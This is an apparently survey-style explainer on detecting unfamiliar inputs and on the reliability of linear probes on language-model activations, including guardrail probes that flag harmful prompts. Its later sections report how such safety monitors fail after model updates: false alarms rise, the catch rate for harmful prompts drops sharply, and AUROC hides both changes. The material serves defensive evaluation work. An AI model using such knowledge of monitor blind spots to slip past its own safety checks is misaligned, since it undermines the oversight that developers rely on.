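A detector can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs if we can assume a gap between them and familiar ones. Suppose every unfamiliar input lies at least a distance r from everything the familiar source can produce. With enough training data, nearly every familiar input will have a training example within r/2. A nearest-neighbour detector with its threshold at r/2 then accepts nearly all familiar inputs and rejects all unfamiliar ones. However, the amount of data needed can grow quickly with the number of measurements. Dividing the range of each measurement into ten intervals gives ten cells for one measurement and ten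 billion for ten. Using a network's features reduces the number of dimensions but may close the gap, as it did for the dogs and trucks. Training with outliers instead relies on an assumption about which unfamiliar inputs will turn up.

A different assumption supports a guarantee about new classes. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, assume that old and new inputs come from the same stream, so that their order carries no information. If M of the n labelled examples belong to classes seen only once, their simplest test uses the number

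(M + 1) / (n + 1)

The number of species seen only once indicates how often new ones turn up. With 999 labelled animals and 49 species seen once, the test for a new species gives (49 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.05. A system that treats the next animal as a known species whenever this value is 0.05 or less will mistake a new species for a known one at most 5% of the time. Other versions of the test also use the animal's features. Xie and colleagues distinguish this problem from the usual detection problem, in which unfamiliar inputs come from a different source. Their guarantee would cover a rare species in the same forest, but not a knee X-ray sent to chest software through a clerical error.

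### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that these detectors measure the wrong thing, whichever formula they use. Score-based detectors measure uncertainty about which label to assign, while feature-based detectors measure how far an input's features are from those seen in training. As the dogs labelled as trucks showed, neither is a measure of whether the input came from a different source.

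They give examples of both mismatches. Networks tend to be unsure how to label ImageNet photographs that show several objects, and the AUROC for telling these from unfamiliar images was about 0.6. In another test, a network learned to separate aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537.

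Li and colleagues tested how much information the features contain by training a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar ones, which no real detector could do. The classifier still made errors on hard collections, even with a very large network, DINOv2. They call these errors irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a curved boundary might separate features that a flat one can't.

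In another test, the Mahalanobis detector used only the feature directions that best separated a given unfamiliar collection from the familiar data. Its AUROC rose by more than ten points on average, but directions chosen for one collection made detection worse on others. The features contained much of the useful information, but the detector had no means of selecting the right directions in advance.

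Rozumnyi and colleagues found something similar in models that match pictures with text. They rated each picture by how much of its similarity fell on the names of ImageNet classes and how much on a list of outside names. For the best model, SigLIP 2, the share of the 655 hard photographs accepted depended on the list:

| Outside names | Accepted at the 95% setting |
|---|---|
| None (best rating using ImageNet names only) | 71.8% |
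| Dictionary words unlike any ImageNet class | 68.9% |
| Close relatives of each class, suggested by GPT-5.4 | 51.3% |
| The true names of the objects in the photographs | 6.0% |

Nobody would have the last list in practice, but it shows that the model could recognise nearly all of these objects once someone specified the alternatives. The choice of list also involved a trade-off. The dictionary words let through 1.2% of the easy plant photographs, averaged over eight models, while the close relatives let through 40.4%.

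The detectors can still be useful despite this critique. Inputs that a model is unsure how to label are often unfamiliar too, and a detector that accepts only 1.2% of plant photographs is valuable if people will send them. Sometimes whether the model can label an input correctly matters more than whether the input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues report that a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted more than 95% of examples from a different collection, SNLI. But SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, so rejecting those examples would have been a mistake if the model could label them correctly.

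Confidence is better than nearest neighbours at catching errors on familiar inputs. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, it separated correct from incorrect predictions on familiar images with an average AUROC of 84.8%, compared with 63.2% for nearest neighbours. Nearest neighbours were better at separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the network had misclassified, with 84.0% against 67.7% for confidence. A hospital that needs to catch both doubtful diagnoses and misdirected X-rays therefore has good reason to use both scores, each with its own threshold.

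## Can the scores of linear probes on language models be trusted on new kinds of text?

For each token of text (a word or part of a word), a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at every layer. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something about the text or the model's answer from those numbers. Most probes are linear, which means they compute w·h + b, where h is the activation vector at one layer, often averaged over the tokens. A sigmoid turns this score into a number that people read as the probability that an answer is correct or a prompt is harmful. The language model stays fixed while the probe trains, so the probe is the same kind of classifier as in the running example, with thousands of inputs instead of two.

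Probes need very little extra computation, because the model produces the activations anyway. In experiments in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), running a probe took less computation than generating a single token. Developers already use probes to guard against misuse of models open to the public, according to *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026).

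### What can go wrong

On a new kind of text, the direction w may no longer track the label. A probe trained on quiz answers might have learned to detect how famous the answer is, which would be little help in judging a summary. In other cases the direction still tracks the label, but the scores have shifted or spread out. If every score rises by 1, harmful prompts still score higher than benign ones, but more benign prompts cross a threshold set earlier. A probe may also give a probability near 0 or 1 for text unlike anything in its training data.

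Linear probes can be unduly certain about unfamiliar text because the score w·h + b keeps growing as the activation vector h moves along w, whether or not the training data contained similar vectors. This also makes thresholds fragile, since any shift in the activations along w changes the score in proportion, without limit. Linear growth does not explain why a probe's direction stops tracking the label. Shortening the weight vector would make such a probe less confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

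### When the direction stops working

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, built a test called ProbeDrift for probes that predict whether a model's answer is good. They tested the probes on four question-answering and two summarisation datasets. For each test dataset, they trained probes on 1,800 examples, either from the same dataset or from sources increasingly unlike it.

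They scored the probes by the prediction-rejection ratio. To compute it, they discarded the answers with the lowest confidence first and tracked the average quality of the rest. A ratio of 1 means the probe ranked the answers perfectly, 0 means it did no better than chance, and a negative ratio means it did worse. Another model, AlignScore, rated the quality of each answer by comparing it with a reference. The table gives results for a probe on the middle layer.

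| Probe's training data | Llama-3.1-8B, short answers | Gemma-2-9B, short answers | Llama-3.1-8B, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Nine other datasets | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| No probe, sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 |

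Sequence probability, the probability that the language model assigned to its own answer, needs no training. Yet on short answers the probe beat it only for Llama, and only on the dataset the training examples came from. On long answers, neither was much use outside the training data.

The prediction-rejection ratio depends only on how the answers rank, so changing the threshold or temperature would not have improved these results. The activations still contained the information, because new linear probes trained on each dataset did well on it, but the information lay in a different direction. Stacey and colleagues fitted a simple linear model to the activations and measured the rank correlation between its predictions and answer quality on medical questions. The correlation was 0.35 when the linear model was trained on the same dataset and −0.09 when it was trained on summaries.

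The probe in the table is a small four-layer neural network, not a linear classifier. In a reduced version of the test, averaged over both language models, its ratio was 0.58 on familiar data and 0.25 when it had been trained on a different task. A linear probe trained by gradient descent had ratios of 0.52 and 0.26, so the extra layers did not reduce the drop. A linear probe fitted by solving the least-squares equations exactly did much worse, with ratios of 0.39 and 0.05. Both models have more activations per layer than there were training examples (1,800), so the exact solution probably fitted chance patterns in the labels.

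Some design choices matter much more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. On Llama's short answers, a last-layer probe scored 0.54 when trained on the same dataset, not far below the middle-layer probe, but −0.14 when trained on a different task. The size of the decline also depends on how the answers are judged. When the training data came from a different task, the middle-layer probe's score fell from 0.68 to 0.48 with GPT-5 as the judge, a smaller drop than the one in the table, from 0.63 to 0.35 with AlignScore.

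Stacey and colleagues also tried a remedy called Hybrid Back-Off, which computes the Mahalanobis distance of each answer's activations from the training activations. It gives the probe and sequence probability equal weight for the nearest answers, reduces the probe's weight as the distance grows, and ignores the probe beyond the median distance of the training examples. On Llama's short answers it scored 0.66 on familiar data, 0.61 with nine other training datasets, and 0.57 in the harder settings, where it reproduced sequence probability. On long answers it had no useful alternative to the probe.

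### When an update moves the scores

Replacing the language model can also change a probe's input. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained logistic-regression probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold so that it flagged 1% of benign ones. They then kept the probe and threshold fixed, replaced the language model with an updated version, and ran the same kinds of prompts through it. They made 18 comparisons, covering 16 public updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters.

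In ten comparisons the false-alarm rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by more than half. In the worst case, moving from the base version of Mistral-7B to the version trained to follow instructions raised the false-alarm rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC for telling harmful prompts from benign ones fell from 0.917 to 0.911, the largest AUROC change in any comparison. On a separate set of 250 safe prompts, a probe at another layer of the same model flagged 5.3% before the update and 48.0% after it.

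False alarms fell only once, when Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2. This was arguably more dangerous, because the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught also dropped, from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC moved only from 0.978 to 0.973. A developer who checked only AUROC would have seen no reason to act in either case.

The mean and spread of the benign scores account for most of this. If the scores are roughly Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation d, the false-alarm rate at a threshold T is

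1 − Φ((T − m)/d)

where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian curve. A threshold for 1% lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, out in the tail, where small movements have large effects:

| Change in the benign scores | False-alarm rate at the old threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| Mean rises by half a standard deviation | 3.4% |
| Spread grows by 20% | 2.6% |
| Both | 6.4% |

With Gaussian scores, a rise of 1.3 standard deviations in the mean would give 15%. If the harmful scores shift and stretch in the same way, the ranking of harmful and benign prompts stays the same, so AUROC does not change.

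Shire and Kim tested this account by shifting and stretching the old benign scores to match the new mean and spread, then counting how many crossed the threshold. In their second set of updates, this reproduced the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 cases. Many of those cases had barely changed. Among the 22 that changed more, the figure was 77.3%, or 40.9% when they matched only the mean. The calculation explains the change only after the fact, because it uses the updated model's scores on the same prompts.

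The score moves because the activations change a lot and a small part of that change lies along w. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 steps on conversations chosen for safety. The average benign activation vector moved by 51 units, measured in standard deviations of the activations. This movement was nearly at right angles to w, with a cosine of 0.041, but it still included about 2 units along w. Fine-tuning on general instructions moved the average by 29 units, with a cosine of −0.001 and so almost no movement along w. Across the layers, the false-alarm rate rose to as much as 21 times its target after the safety training and 1.6 times after the general training.

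Resetting the threshold works because the probe still ranks prompts in much the same order after the model is updated. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through each updated model and reset the threshold so that 1% of them scored above it. This needed no new labels, and in the nine comparisons that tested it, the average false-alarm rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Detection did not always recover fully. In the worst case, the probe caught 71.3% of harmful prompts before the update and 62.6% after the reset.

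It is less clear how often an ordinary update causes such trouble. Eight thresholds failed in the first nine comparisons, where the instruction-following models received prompts without the chat formatting they were trained on. Three failed in the other nine, where those models received their usual formatting. The two groups also covered different sorts of update, so the formatting may not explain the difference in failures.

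Resetting the threshold for a new kind of text requires benign examples of that text, because a legal contract or a page of code may score quite differently from the old prompts. Shire and Kim cite concurrent work in which resetting the threshold on benign inputs from another population left the false-alarm rate off target.

Bakker and Louizos changed the probe's input instead. They described each text by the angles between its activation vector and those of several hundred fixed example texts, and trained the probe on those angles. Because an angle can't exceed 180 degrees, the score has a maximum once the weights are fixed. The probe also works on a different language model, as long as that model processes the same example texts. On average, transferred probes kept at least 85% of the original probe's margin above chance in AUROC, and they lost less than ordinary probes after model updates.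 But AUROC doesn't measure whether an old threshold still suits the new scores, so these probes may need the same reset.

### Confidence that outlasts accuracy

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report a much worse failure. They trained logistic regression to recognise toxic comments from a language model's activations at the last token, then altered the test activations to simulate a model update. AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to 0.50, no better than guessing, and accuracy fell to 51.7%. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8.

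Errors can be so confident because the score is linear. Adding noise ε to an embedding adds w·ε to its score, which can move the score across the boundary but doesn't tend to leave it near zero. Suppose every toxic comment scores 2 and every harmless one −2, so every prediction is correct and has 88% confidence. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4 in the score reduces accuracy to 69%, yet average confidence stays at about 88%. Sahoo and colleagues still found confident errors after scaling every embedding to length 1, which limits the score much as layer normalisation does.

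The collapse itself is harder to accept. Sahoo and colleagues describe a drift of 0.02 as a turn of about one degree. In the version with random noise, though, the 0.02 applies to each of 896 coordinates, so the noise vector has a length of about 0.6 and turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. Even a turn that large should not reduce the classifier to guessing. They estimate a typical score of 1 and a noise variance of 0.36, which would leave about 95% of such inputs on the correct side of the boundary.

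They also tested a drift that adds the same vector to every embedding. Apart from the effect of rescaling to length 1, this shifts every score by the same amount, so AUROC should barely change. They report that it collapsed here too, so something besides the drift they describe may have contributed. The real updates in Shire and Kim's study barely changed AUROC, so this experiment is better evidence that confidence can hide a failure than that updates usually cause one.

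### Probes against the model's stated confidence

Several studies find that probes are better calibrated than the confidence a language model states when asked, sometimes on new datasets as well. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on models that judge which of two answers is better. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied a model that forecasts news events. Their main probe applies a linear layer to products of activations, so its score can grow even faster than a linear probe's. The table shows expected calibration error on data from sources the probes were not trained on.

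| Model | New data | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B as a judge | JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.077 |
| Llama 70B as a judge | RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.067 |
| 8-billion-parameter forecaster | Sports news | 0.089 | 0.064 |
| 8-billion-parameter forecaster | Al Jazeera news | 0.178 | 0.140 |

The probes kept their lead on three of the four, but the forecaster's probe had more than three times as much error on Al Jazeera news as on familiar questions, where its error was only 0.044. On RewardBench, the probe did worse than stated confidence for all eight judges that Radharapu and colleagues tested. They attribute this to RewardBench being easier. The judges were right more often there, so their usual high stated confidence happened to fit, while the probes' confidence was too low. As with the underconfident image models, a low calibration error on new data may be partly luck.

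The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on labelled answers and the stated confidence was not. On familiar forecasting questions, the two ranked right and wrong answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for stated confidence. The probe's advantage there was that its confidence was better scaled, and recalibration can also correct the scale of stated confidence. Yang and colleagues found that, on a set of hard factual questions, isotonic regression reduced the Brier score of Qwen3-8B's stated confidence from 0.467 to 0.027, slightly better than the probe's 0.031. For gpt-oss-20b, recalibrated stated confidence beat the probe on six of seven datasets and tied on the other, but for Olmo-3-7B the probe won on all seven.

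Sarfati and colleagues found a clearer advantage for probes in mathematics. They trained a probe on one collection of problems and tested it on competition problems from other sources. For the original Qwen3-8B, the probe separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for a measure based on the model's own token probabilities. The probe's calibration error was 0.083, compared with 0.270 for the best alternative. For a version of the model trained to state its confidence accurately, the probe still had the higher AUROC, but its calibration error was 0.143, compared with 0.125 for stated confidence after recalibration.

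This looks like the opposite of the ProbeDrift result, where token probabilities usually did better. The most likely reason is that the new text here was closer to the training text. Competition problems resemble the mathematics the probe was trained on, while in ProbeDrift even the probes that stayed within question answering were trained on medical questions and tested on trivia, science and conversation.
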